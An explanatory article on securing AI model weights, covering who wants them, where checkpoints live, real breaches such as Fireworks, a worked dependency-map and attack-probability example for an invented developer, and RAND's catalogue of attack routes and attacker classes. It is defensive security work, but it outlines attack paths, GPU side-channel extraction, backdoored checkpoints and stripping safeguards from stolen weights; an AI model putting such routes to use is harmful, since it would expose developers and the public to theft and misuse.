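# Protecting AI model weights: how developers can map their dependencies, and what follows from a compromise

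## Model weights, the systems that hold them, and who wants them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with its weights through many layers to get a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over a very large amount of text, until the predictions are good. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable of their time) private and sell access over the internet. Keeping the weights private means protecting the file and also the storage, login systems, software suppliers, rented machines and people it depends on, because control of any of these may give control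 of the weights.

The size of the file is the number of weights, or parameters, times the bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Storing each number in a single byte would halve that but make the model somewhat less accurate. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated in its study of weight security that frontier models already reached terabytes, and expected them to grow. The size helps the defender a little, since a transfer that large is easier to notice. The model's architecture, meaning its design before training, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorise it and leave with it.

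### Why a copy is worth having

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, but the weights are worth stealing because training a model costs so much more than running it. To run the model, the thief also needs computing power and the architecture, and RAND thinks it may be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

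*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI by prior approval, calls getting the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This is a little too strong, because someone who had trained the model would also have the data, the training code and a staff who could build the next one. Without these, a thief is left with a model that becomes outdated, though this hardly matters to a buyer who needs one good model now.

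Someone who steals a model's weights has more freedom to misuse the model than a paying customer does. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the weights could remove those safeguards and pass the unrestricted model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to deploy models safely.

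Criminals might want model weights to sell or hold for ransom. Competitors might want them to save years of work, and states might want them for military and intelligence use or to close a technological gap. Insiders (employees, contractors or partners who misuse their access) may act for any of these reasons or for their own. RAND instead sorts attackers by capability, into five classes ranging from amateurs to the most capable states.

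### A checkpoint from training to deletion

During training, a model's weights are spread across the memory of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic, and they change at every step. The training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage, so that a hardware failure loses hours of work rather than the whole run. The researchers who launch and debug the run can access the weights at this stage, as can the cluster's administrators, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, and every software library that the training program loads.

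*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, describes training as more tightly controlled than serving, because the parameters are short-lived and stay within a few closely managed clusters. That seems fair for parameters in accelerator memory but is less fair for saved checkpoints, which can pile up during a long run and outlast it.

A stored checkpoint is an ordinary set of files, and access to it depends on credentials. An identity service checks who is requesting access, a key service may hold the key that decrypts the files, and backup software makes further copies. Storage administrators and whoever runs the identity service can therefore reach the files, as can the cloud company if the developer rents the storage. So can any program with a valid access token, or anyone who steals that token.

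Before release, the developer tests the model's abilities and how dangerous it is. Many tests only involve sending the model questions and reading its answers. Others require the weights, for instance when testers retrain a model to see what it could do without its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can also give outside auditors full access before release. Each such arrangement gives more people, and often more machines, access to the weights.

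Evaluation jobs also carry their own credentials. Fireworks AI runs open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) for more than 10,000 business customers. In October 2026, the company found that an intruder had used its internal credentials to reach the settings of evaluation jobs in some customers' accounts. Those customers had stored keys and tokens in these settings (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

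Once a model goes into service the copies multiply. To meet demand, developers rent accelerators in other companies' data centres as well as using their own. When a serving machine starts up, it loads the weights into the accelerators' memory, where they stay, unchanged, for as long as the service runs. The developer controls the software on a rented machine but not the hardware under it. Jain and colleagues identify three positions from which an outsider could read the weights there:

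- a neighbouring customer's machine on the same network, or a host with altered drivers
- another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed interconnect
- a person with physical access, who could attach a probing device to the server

Earlier experiments suggest the danger is real. In an attack called Hermes, researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly by monitoring traffic between a computer's processor and its GPU. In another, called TunnelS, researchers copied the contents of GPU memory over that connection while it was idle, without interrupting the model's work. Both attacks succeed partly because standard software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out the model's structure from raw bytes alone.

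Confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates a running program from the machine's owner, is a partial defence. It encrypts the traffic and restricts who may read the memory, but leaves the weights unencrypted inside GPU memory. Jain and colleagues say it also adds 10 to 20% delay, which is why most services run without it. They are recommending their own alternative, which scrambles the memory layout, and the attacks are research demonstrations that assume an attacker is already in position. Regardless of these caveats, a developer that rents a data centre has to trust its operator. Owning the building removes the risk from an outside operator and other tenants, but the developer must still trust the technicians, the chip suppliers and its own administrators.

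When a developer deletes a checkpoint from the main store, copies can remain in backups, on evaluation machines, and on disks that a cloud company will later retire. The people who run these systems can still access the weights until they erase those copies. Destroying the decryption key makes the encrypted copies useless, provided that nobody kept the key or an unencrypted copy. Deletion does not affect copies that someone has already taken from these systems. Notion, a maker of workplace software and a Fireworks customer, deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems on 4 November 2026. Four days later, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), it learned that the data exposed in the breach included transcripts of its users' AI chats.

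### Copied, altered or made unusable

Security engineers sort compromises by whether the owner loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails when someone reads or copies data without permission, as when a thief downloads a checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged. Integrity fails when someone alters data without permission. An intruder who can write to the checkpoint store might replace a model with a version that contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. Availability fails when the rightful users can no longer use the data. If ransomware encrypted a developer's only checkpoints, the developer could lose the whole training run.

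These failures can lead to one another, and the events around Fireworks involved all of them. Cursor, a coding tool company, had issued Fireworks a key that, according to Cursor, opened a store of records from its coding agents. The records contained unredacted credentials. This exposure led to a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, which Cursor's marketplace cache served for about 11 hours on 29 October. The loss of confidentiality had thus led to a loss of integrity, though in software rather than in weights. Meanwhile, Notion took the sensible precaution of cutting its connection to Fireworks and switching off a feature that relied on it, which caused a loss of availability for its customers. David cautions that none of the companies' public statements confirm that a single intrusion caused all the downstream incidents.

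Protection against one failure can make another more likely. Spare copies guard against loss but give a thief more targets. An isolated machine is hard to steal from, but RAND points out that commercial models have to be online and highly available, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. RAND's study covers only the confidentiality of weights, though developers also have to protect their integrity and availability.

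### Misuse through the ordinary interface

Much of what news reports call stealing AI doesn't involve weights. Customers use a commercial model by sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back. Someone may trick the model into answering a request it should refuse, or use another person's account. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some victims before anyone revoked the access.

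That is expensive, but it ends when the provider cancels the credentials. The developer can also log what the intruder asks, filter the answers and change the model. None of these measures work against someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, falls somewhere between. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of requests, since at least late 2024. Blocking the accounts stops further copying but does not remove what the new model has already learned. But the copier gets only part of the original's ability and still has to pay for a training run, although the agencies say distillation makes that run much shorter and cheaper.

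### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND described at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible because people with permitted access leaked those files, without anyone breaking in.

The Fireworks breach is the nearest thing to a confirmed theft since. On 9 November 2026 the company reported that the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks linked the intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group. It is not clear from the public accounts whose models they were, or whether "incomplete" means half-trained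 models or fragments of finished ones. Because Fireworks mostly serves open-weight models, some of the files may have been customers' adaptations of weights that anyone can download. Criminals therefore reached somebody's stored weights, but no developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a complete frontier model as of early December 2026.

That is not very reassuring. Stealing a file by copying it leaves the original in place, so the victim has to detect the copying itself, and an attacker with valid credentials looks much like a legitimate user. Uber, whose data the intruders also reached, reported that its alerts did not fire when someone used its vendor's real credentials to read drivers' licence data.

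Early findings are also unreliable. In its first bulletin on the October intrusion, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models, and the incomplete weights came to light about a month after the company discovered the breach. Notion heard on 2 November that the exposed data included only synthetic test material, on 6 November that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November what the final dataset was. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a large public host of AI models, announced a breach while still working out whether it affected partner or customer data, according to the notice reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A company that closed its inquiry early might honestly but wrongly report no theft.

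Some victims might also keep quiet. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general about stolen personal data, but weights are not personal data. A developer whose weights were stolen would have commercial reasons to say little, and a government that stole them would have strong reasons not to disclose the theft.

A rough calculation shows how much the lack of publicly confirmed thefts should lower the estimated probability that one has happened. Let p be the probability, before looking at the public record, that at least one theft has happened, and q the probability that such a theft would by now be publicly confirmed. If the record contains no confirmed thefts, the probability of a theft falls from p to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). Suppose p is 20%. If q is 90%, the probability falls to about 2%. If q is 25%, it falls only to about 16%. These inputs are illustrative, and q surely differs between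 attackers. Criminals who posted a frontier model online or sold it widely would soon attract attention, so the lack of confirmed thefts is decent evidence that this has not happened. It is very weak evidence that no state has copied a model and run it in its own data centres.

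## How to map a developer's dependencies, with a worked example

A developer may never find out that someone copied its weights, so it has to work out beforehand which compromises would lead to them. A dependency map, which records what each asset relies on and what control of one gives over another, helps with this. To make and use one, a developer can:

1. list its assets, including people and suppliers
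2. draw an arrow from A to B wherever control of A gives access to B
3. follow the arrows from each asset to find its blast radius, meaning everything an attacker can reach after taking it over
4. rate the harm if someone copies, alters or destroys each asset
5. find the few points through which most paths to the weights run
6. decide where to spend

The arrows are the easiest part to skip, because most companies already keep lists of what they own and protect the items that look most valuable. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, a 2015 essay by John Lambert, gives an example of what such lists leave out. Hundreds of employees log in to one shared server. An intruder there can steal the passwords of two people who administer two workstations. On those workstations, the intruder can steal the passwords of two more people, who administer the company's most valuable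 machine. The shared server therefore needs as much protection as that machine, which a list would not show.

### Listing the assets

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, uses a method called crown jewels analysis to find the assets whose failure would make an organisation fail at its purpose. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) starts from the organisation's objectives, then identifies the tasks that serve each objective, the functions each task needs, and the particular equipment those functions depend on. In one example, a power company loses the gateway between its office network and its control network. Operators can then no longer monitor electricity distribution, so the company may be unable to supply electricity safely.

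An AI developer can work down from an objective in the same way. If the objective is to keep a model available to customers, someone has to load the weights onto serving machines. That requires decrypting them, which requires the key service. Kertzner and colleagues warn that often no single person understands everything that depends on an asset, so the analyst has to interview managers, administrators, engineers and technicians.

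To list its software, a developer can use a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a program's components with their versions and suppliers. Interviews are a poor way to gather this information because a training program may load many libraries that nobody on the staff chose directly. When someone finds a flaw in a library, the developer can search its bills of materials to see which systems contain that library.

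A bill of materials for AI adds the things a model is made from, such as datasets and any earlier model the developer built on. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) names seven data components that could serve as headings in such a bill: training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights, and the interfaces and software kits through which people use a model. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), who work at the chip maker Intel, list eight asset types in *Threat Modeling for AI*, including test results. These are easy to overlook, but a record of where a model fails can help someone attack it.

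A bill of materials lists what a system contains but not who can change it, and its accuracy depends on the supplier who wrote it. Developers can therefore use one to help build a dependency map, but it can't replace the map.

Larkfield is an invented developer whose engineers work on laptops and sign in through one identity service. They keep their code in a repository, and a build system turns it into programs, using outside libraries stored in a package cache. A training cluster runs the programs and writes encrypted checkpoints to checkpoint storage, while a key service holds the decryption keys. Larkfield serves the finished model from a rented fleet of machines, and customers reach it through a customer interface. A labelling contractor rates the model's answers for use in training. That makes twelve entries, counting the customers and their data as one, while a real developer would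 have thousands.

### Drawing and following the arrows

The rule for arrows comes from the clean source principle. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* explains that anything that controls an object is a security dependency of that object and must be at least as trustworthy as the object. Control also passes along a chain, so if A controls B, an attacker who controls A also controls B.

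SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) applies this to a code repository. The repository depends on an outside identity service as well as its own permission settings, because those settings give rights to user accounts and many of the accounts sign in through the service. The repository is only as secure as that service, so Larkfield's map has arrows from the identity service to the repository and to every other system that staff sign in to.

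| Asset | Control of it gives direct access to | Other assets reached in all | Gives readable weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's laptop | repository, training cluster | 9 | yes |
| Identity service | laptop, repository, build system, package cache, training cluster, checkpoint storage, key service, serving fleet, customer interface | 10 | yes |
| Code repository | build system | 8 | yes |
| Build system | package cache, training cluster, serving fleet, customer interface | 7 | yes |
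| Package cache | build system, training cluster | 7 | yes |
| Training cluster | checkpoint storage, key service | 2 | yes |
| Checkpoint storage | none | 0 | only with the key service |
| Key service | none | 0 | only with checkpoint storage |
| Rented serving fleet | customers | 1 | yes |
| Labelling contractor | none | 0 | no |
| Customer interface | customers | 1 | no |
| Customers | none | 0 | no |

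To fill in the third column, a developer starts with the assets that a given asset gives direct access to, adds everything those give access to, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. From the package cache, the first round adds the build system and the training cluster, because both install libraries from it. The next adds the serving fleet, the customer interface, the checkpoint storage and the key service. The last adds the customers, bringing the total to seven. The build system also publishes Larkfield's own packages to the cache, but this loop doesn't change the total because each asset is counted only once.

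A developer can follow the arrows forwards from an asset to see what its compromise would lead to, and backwards from the weights to see what they depend on. MITRE (2021) gives hospitals the same advice for its own diagrams, which have the objectives at the top, so hospitals read down for dependencies and up for impact.

A simple arrow can't represent Larkfield's encrypted checkpoints and their keys, because a thief needs both to read the weights. Researchers who study attacks on office networks solve this with attack graphs, in which an attack step needs all of its preconditions, but any one successful step is enough to gain a privilege. Larkfield can join the arrows from storage and the key service to show that a thief needs access to both. The encryption doesn't help against someone who controls the training cluster, because training jobs have permission to use both storage and the key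 service.

The labelling contractor can't log in to anything and has no arrow in the table, but it could still do harm because it supplies data that changes the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues handle such cases by grading access, from reading the whole of an asset, to reading part of it, to inferring its properties from outside, to only observing how often others use it. They grade the power to change an asset in a similar way, and note that this power usually weakens as it passes along a chain. For example, someone who can rewrite a training dataset at will can only influence the resulting model. Larkfield therefore needs one set of arrows for copying and another for altering, and the contractor appears only in the second set.

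### Rating the harm

Business impact analysis is the usual tool for rating harm. Companies have mostly used it to plan for outages, by asking how long they could manage without each system. *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the US standards agency NIST, extends it to theft and tampering. It cites a scale of low, moderate and high, meaning limited, serious and severe harm, and advises rating the worst case, such as a shop's website failing on its busiest day. Quinn and colleagues also think consistent ratings usually matter more than exact ones.

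Larkfield's ratings, which are invented, count only the harm from the asset itself and leave out whatever an attacker could go on to reach.

| Asset | Copied | Altered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's laptop | moderate | low | low |
| Identity service | moderate | moderate | high |
| Code repository | high | moderate | low |
| Build system | low | moderate | moderate |
| Package cache | low | low | moderate |
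| Training cluster | high | high | high |
| Checkpoint storage | low | moderate | high |
| Key service | low | moderate | high |
| Rented serving fleet | high | high | high |
| Labelling contractor | moderate | moderate | low |
| Customer interface | moderate | moderate | high |
| Customers | high | moderate | moderate |

Encryption reduces the harm if someone copies the checkpoint storage, but it doesn't help if the storage is lost. It also adds a new risk, because Larkfield can't use any of its encrypted checkpoints if the key service fails and it has no spare keys.

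Control of Larkfield's package cache leads to the weights in one step. The cache still looks like the least important system Larkfield owns, because its contents are mostly public and engineers could download them again. In Quinn and colleagues' method, assets inherit the priority of the functions they support, so the cache would be raised to high priority. MITRE says one purpose of its analysis is to find hidden crown jewels like this. Larkfield's case is plausible, since a shared package service was involved in the July 2026 breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

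*Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) sets out NIST's method for ranking systems and components. An organisation sets its procedure, then rates its programmes, the systems each programme uses and the components in each system. It then reviews the results from the bottom up, looking for components that several systems share and parts that come from a single supplier. A component's rating generally doesn't exceed that of the most critical system it supports. This limits how high the cache's rating can go, while the clean source principle sets a minimum for its protection. Together, these rules imply that a component that can fully control the training cluster should get the same rating as the cluster.

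Paulsen and colleagues also want only a small number of components to rate high. Larkfield falls far short of this, because nine of its twelve assets should inherit the top rating. Seven give readable weights on their own, and another two do so together. Paulsen and colleagues suggest that when too many components rate high, many of them are either outside the programme's control or not really so critical, but a better explanation for Larkfield is that too many systems can reach the weights. Marking some of them down would shorten the list without making the weights safer. To do both, Larkfield has to remove some of the dependencies that the arrows on its map represent.

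### Where the paths meet

A small network shows how to choose which arrows to remove. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) describes a network with a workstation, a file server and a database server. An attacker at the workstation has three ways to gain full control of the database server. Two go through different services on the file server, and one goes straight to the database server. Blocking either service on the file server closes only one of the three paths. All three end with the same software flaw on the database server, so repairing it closes every path to full control, although the attacker could still get in as an ordinary user.

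At Larkfield, suppose that outsiders are most likely to start with a laptop, by tricking an engineer, or with the package cache, by planting a malicious library. From these two assets there are seven paths to a system that holds readable weights:

- laptop → training cluster
- laptop → repository → build system → training cluster
- laptop → repository → build system → package cache → training cluster
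- laptop → repository → build system → serving fleet
- package cache → training cluster
- package cache → build system → training cluster
- package cache → build system → serving fleet

Five of the seven paths go through the build system. The other two follow the direct arrows from the laptop and the cache to the training cluster. Larkfield could remove these arrows by letting engineers run only jobs that the build system has produced, with all libraries already inside. Every path would then go through the build system, so protecting it well would protect the weights from both starting points. However, researchers could no longer try things directly on the cluster, which they would probably resent.

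Larkfield can also weaken a dependency without removing it. Google describes a program that sends configuration files to a set of web servers. If the program can log in to the servers with broad rights, anyone who steals its credentials in effect controls all of them. If instead a separate system signs each file and the servers reject unsigned ones, the program can deliver files but can't forge them. Signing the software that goes to the serving fleet would limit the build system in the same way, as long as the build system doesn't hold the signing key.

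None of this helps if someone takes over the identity service, which has its own direct arrows to the cluster and the fleet.

### The chance of reaching the weights

Counting paths treats an easy path and a nearly impossible one alike, so the developer next estimates how likely each step is to succeed. Suppose a capable criminal group spends a year trying to steal Larkfield's weights and has a 50% chance of taking over an engineer's laptop. From there, the group can try two paths. All the numbers are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

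On the direct path, the group uses the engineer's access to enter the training cluster (40%) and copies a checkpoint out before anyone stops it (50%). The chance of success is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

On the code path, the group gets a malicious change into the repository (40%), the build system sends it to the serving fleet without any test catching it (50%), and the group copies the weights out of the fleet (50%). The chance is

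0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The tempting way to combine these is to multiply the chances of failure, which gives 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%. This is wrong, because both paths begin with the same laptop, and if the group never gets a laptop then both fail together. The shared step should enter the sum only once. Given a laptop, the direct path succeeds 20% of the time and the code path 10%, so the right figure is

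0.5 × [1 − (0.80 × 0.90)] = 0.14, or 14%.

An error of half a percentage point hardly matters, but it grows with the number of paths. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which an attacker must succeed at one step and then at any one of five others. Each of the six steps has a 50% chance of success. The correct probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵), about 48%. Treating the five paths as independent gives 1 − 0.75⁵, about 76%. In the paper's attack graphs drawn from working networks, paths were rarely independent.

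Larkfield now adds two-party approval, a rule that no one person can access or move an asset alone. A second employee has to approve every request to read a full checkpoint and every change to the code. Suppose the group gets past the second person 20% of the time, by fooling them or by taking over their laptop too. The direct path then succeeds 4% of the time from a captured laptop and the code path 2%, which gives

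0.5 × [1 − (0.96 × 0.98)] = 0.03, or 3%.

A fall from 14% to 3% looks like a great success. But this calculation has a shared component of its own. Google identifies it as a key weakness of such rules in large organisations: all the approvers use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several or even all of them. Suppose that at Larkfield there is a 30% chance that a group with one laptop can use the management software to capture the rest. It can then approve its own requests, and the rule is worthless. In the other 70% of cases the rule works as before. The chance of theft becomes

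0.5 × [(0.3 × 0.28) + (0.7 × 0.059)] = 0.063, or about 6%,

which is twice the first estimate.

Treating paths as independent overstates the danger when they share a step, and multiplying safeguards' chances of failure understates it when the safeguards share a component. The second mistake is worse, because a developer that makes it will stop spending too soon.

Google suggests asking for confirmation on a separate, locked-down platform, such as a phone with restricted apps, so that compromising the workstations isn't enough to get a request approved. It also warns that an engineer may not dare to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, especially if the manager is standing over the desk. An approval rule is of little use unless people can refuse, so the 20% in Larkfield's sum depends on how the company treats employees who say no as well as on its software. Narrow requests also help,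 because an approver can judge "copy this checkpoint to that machine" more easily than "give this person administrator rights".

### Where to spend

Singhal and Ou describe commercial tools that calculate risk as the probability that an attack path succeeds times the loss if it does. The table below compares Larkfield's options if a theft would cost it $500 million. The last row is based on the generous assumption that separate phones remove the shared weakness completely.

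| Measure | Chance of theft in a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 14% | $70 million |
| Halve the chance of a laptop takeover | 7% | $35 million |
| Two-party approval on shared workstations | 6.3% | $31 million |
| Two-party approval with separate phones | 3% | $15 million |

On these figures, the phones are worth up to $16 million a year more than approval alone, far more than they would cost. Better laptop security does almost as well as approval on shared workstations, and it would also protect against attacks unrelated to weights. Microsoft warns against buying more of a familiar kind of control, often firewalls, after it has stopped adding meaningful security. A map helps a developer avoid this by showing whether a purchase removes an arrow, weakens one or does neither.

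The $500 million figure is the least reliable number here, and it covers only Larkfield's own loss. If thieves used the model to attack other people's systems, most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so a developer that spends on security in proportion to its own losses will spend too little. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially.

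The experts behind that agenda also ranked the field's needs separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. An open hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to test it. Several authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, a conflict of interest they disclose. These are priorities for the whole field, but a single developer would also do well to make both lists, since its most important measure may take years and there are cheap ones it can start now.

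### An outage at a supplier

Larkfield's arrows so far concern theft and tampering. Mapping availability requires separate arrows, drawn from each asset to whatever would stop working without it. These arrows often lead to suppliers that a thief would ignore.

OpenAI had an outage of this kind on 23 July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), it began during routine network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to other devices, including some that carried traffic into and out of the provider's regions, and removed routes that traffic needed. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they relied on failed or timed out. Some users of ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex saw errors from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. Services first recovered at 11:16 a.m. The provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic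 then switched on across more regions and dropped traffic, which caused a second wave of errors until about 2:26 p.m.

The outage involved no attack or unauthorized access. But OpenAI's products depended on a supplier's maintenance program and security tools, which an engineer listing OpenAI's own machines would probably leave out. The failed requests included checks of images for forbidden content, so the outage affected a safeguard as well as the products. Larkfield's map has the same gap, since it includes the rented fleet but not the network that connects it.

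Running the service in several regions can reduce outages, and OpenAI said it would expand its ability to switch between them. If two regions fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. But the regions did not fail independently in July, when the second wave hit additional regions because they shared the provider's automatic defences. Storing a second copy of the weights would also nearly double the chance of theft, if a thief had the same small, independent chance of breaking into each region's store.

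### How the map can mislead

A missing arrow can distort the analysis more than a wrong number. Suppose the mapper forgot that Larkfield's engineers also install packages from the cache on their laptops, and that one of those laptops belongs to the person who administers the identity service. Adding the two missing arrows increases the cache's blast radius from seven assets to ten, which makes the cache as dangerous as the identity service.

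Some arrows are hard to find by asking people. Microsoft gives the example of a user who has the same password on two networks that are supposed to be separate. Emergency access is another example. Google recommends having a way to bypass the authorisation system if it wrongly locks everyone out, and allowing only a few staff to use it, from rooms with extra physical security. Such a bypass is sensible, but it is also a path to everything behind that system. A developer whose models help build their successors also needs an arrow from the model back to the repository.

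Suppliers are harder still, because a developer may be unable to see inside a contractor's office or a rented data centre. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask developers to write down and justify what they assume about a supplier's security. The developer then has something specific to ask the supplier about, though the assumption may still be wrong.

Even a complete map goes out of date. Engineers change teams, administrators grant temporary rights and forget to remove them, and a newly discovered flaw can create a new dependency overnight. Microsoft's *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability* lists the difficulty of visualising these dependencies, especially as they change, as one reason networks become indefensible. It adds that security tools become targets because of their power over other systems, so each new tool must be added to the map. Paulsen and colleagues recommend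 deciding in advance how long a rating stays valid. For permissions and logins, it is better to redraw the map automatically from the live systems.

The probabilities are guesses, and Homer and colleagues concede that real figures for the chance of a successful attack are virtually impossible to obtain. In the simple version of Larkfield's sum, two-party approval removes about four-fifths of the risk whether the chance of a laptop takeover is 10% or 90%, because that chance multiplies the risk both with and without approval. The result depends much more on the approver. If the group gets past the second person half the time instead of a fifth of the time, approval removes only about half the risk. Larkfield could reasonably trust the ranking of its options more than the 14% figure, and test its approvers with fake requests before trusting even the ranking. The sums also leave out how an attacker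 would adapt, since a real group that finds one path closed will put more effort into the others.

Finally, a good map is valuable to an attacker. Microsoft argues that defenders can have the advantage because they can know their whole network, while attackers have to study it piece by piece. A thief who steals the map removes that advantage. The map could also save the thief a lot of time. According to *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, BloodHound, a free tool released in 2016, finds in seconds attack paths that used to take days or weeks to find by hand. Robbins, who wrote this, helped create BloodHound, but the claim is plausible because searching a graph is easy once someone has collected the data. Larkfield should therefore list the map among its assets, rate the harm from copying it as high, and keep the full version away from the systems it describes. Engineers still need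 to see the parts that cover their own systems, because they are the most likely to notice a missing arrow.

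## The RAND catalogue of attack routes and the resources each level of security needs

Larkfield's map shows where an intruder could go, but the probabilities on it are guesses. To improve them, a developer needs some idea of who might attack and what they can do. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, provides a shared vocabulary for this. It lists the ways someone could steal weights, sorts attackers into five classes, and describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number.

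The study relies heavily on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists. Nevo and colleagues listed an attack method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was, commented on the combined scores, and discussed them in workshops.

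### Thirty-eight routes

The list has 38 methods, which the study calls attack vectors, in nine categories. RAND gives past cases for nearly all of them, including these:

- **Running unauthorised code (4 routes).** A break-in at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.
- **Using existing credentials (4).** Hackers got into Dropbox in 2012 with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn, where an earlier breach had exposed it.
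- **Undermining the access system (4).** The intruders in the SolarWinds breach forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud.
- **Going around the security system (3).** Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.
- **Attacks specific to AI (5).** In December 2022, someone compromised a package that PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, depended on.
- **Reaching isolated data or networks (3).** Researchers got data out of a disconnected computer through its internal speaker.
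- **Physical access (7).** Masked thieves stormed a data centre in Chicago.
- **Supply chain (3).** Thieves reached the network of Target, an American retailer, through a heating and air-conditioning contractor.
- **Human intelligence (5).** Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who worked in American intelligence, because she opposed US policy in Central America. She spied for well over a decade.

Most of these cases had nothing to do with AI, but weights are stored on ordinary computers that ordinary people look after, so most ordinary attacks work on them too. Some of these attacks cost less than many security experts realise. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

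### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues define each class, which they call an operational capacity (OC), by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited expertise | days | $1,000 | hobbyists |
| OC2 | one capable professional | weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or one insider | months | $1 million | crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
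| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | the most capable states, on their top priorities |

The difference between criminals and states is larger than their budgets suggest. An OC4 group also has legal cover, can intercept communications, and has already paid for most of its tools. An OC5 operation draws on access that a state has built up over decades. The top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

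The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points. The table below counts the routes that score 4 or 5, where the attacker has more than a 60% chance of success.

| Category | Routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
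| Existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Access system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Going around security | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Specific to AI | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Isolated data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **All** | **38** | **0** | **2** | **13** | **18** | **29** |

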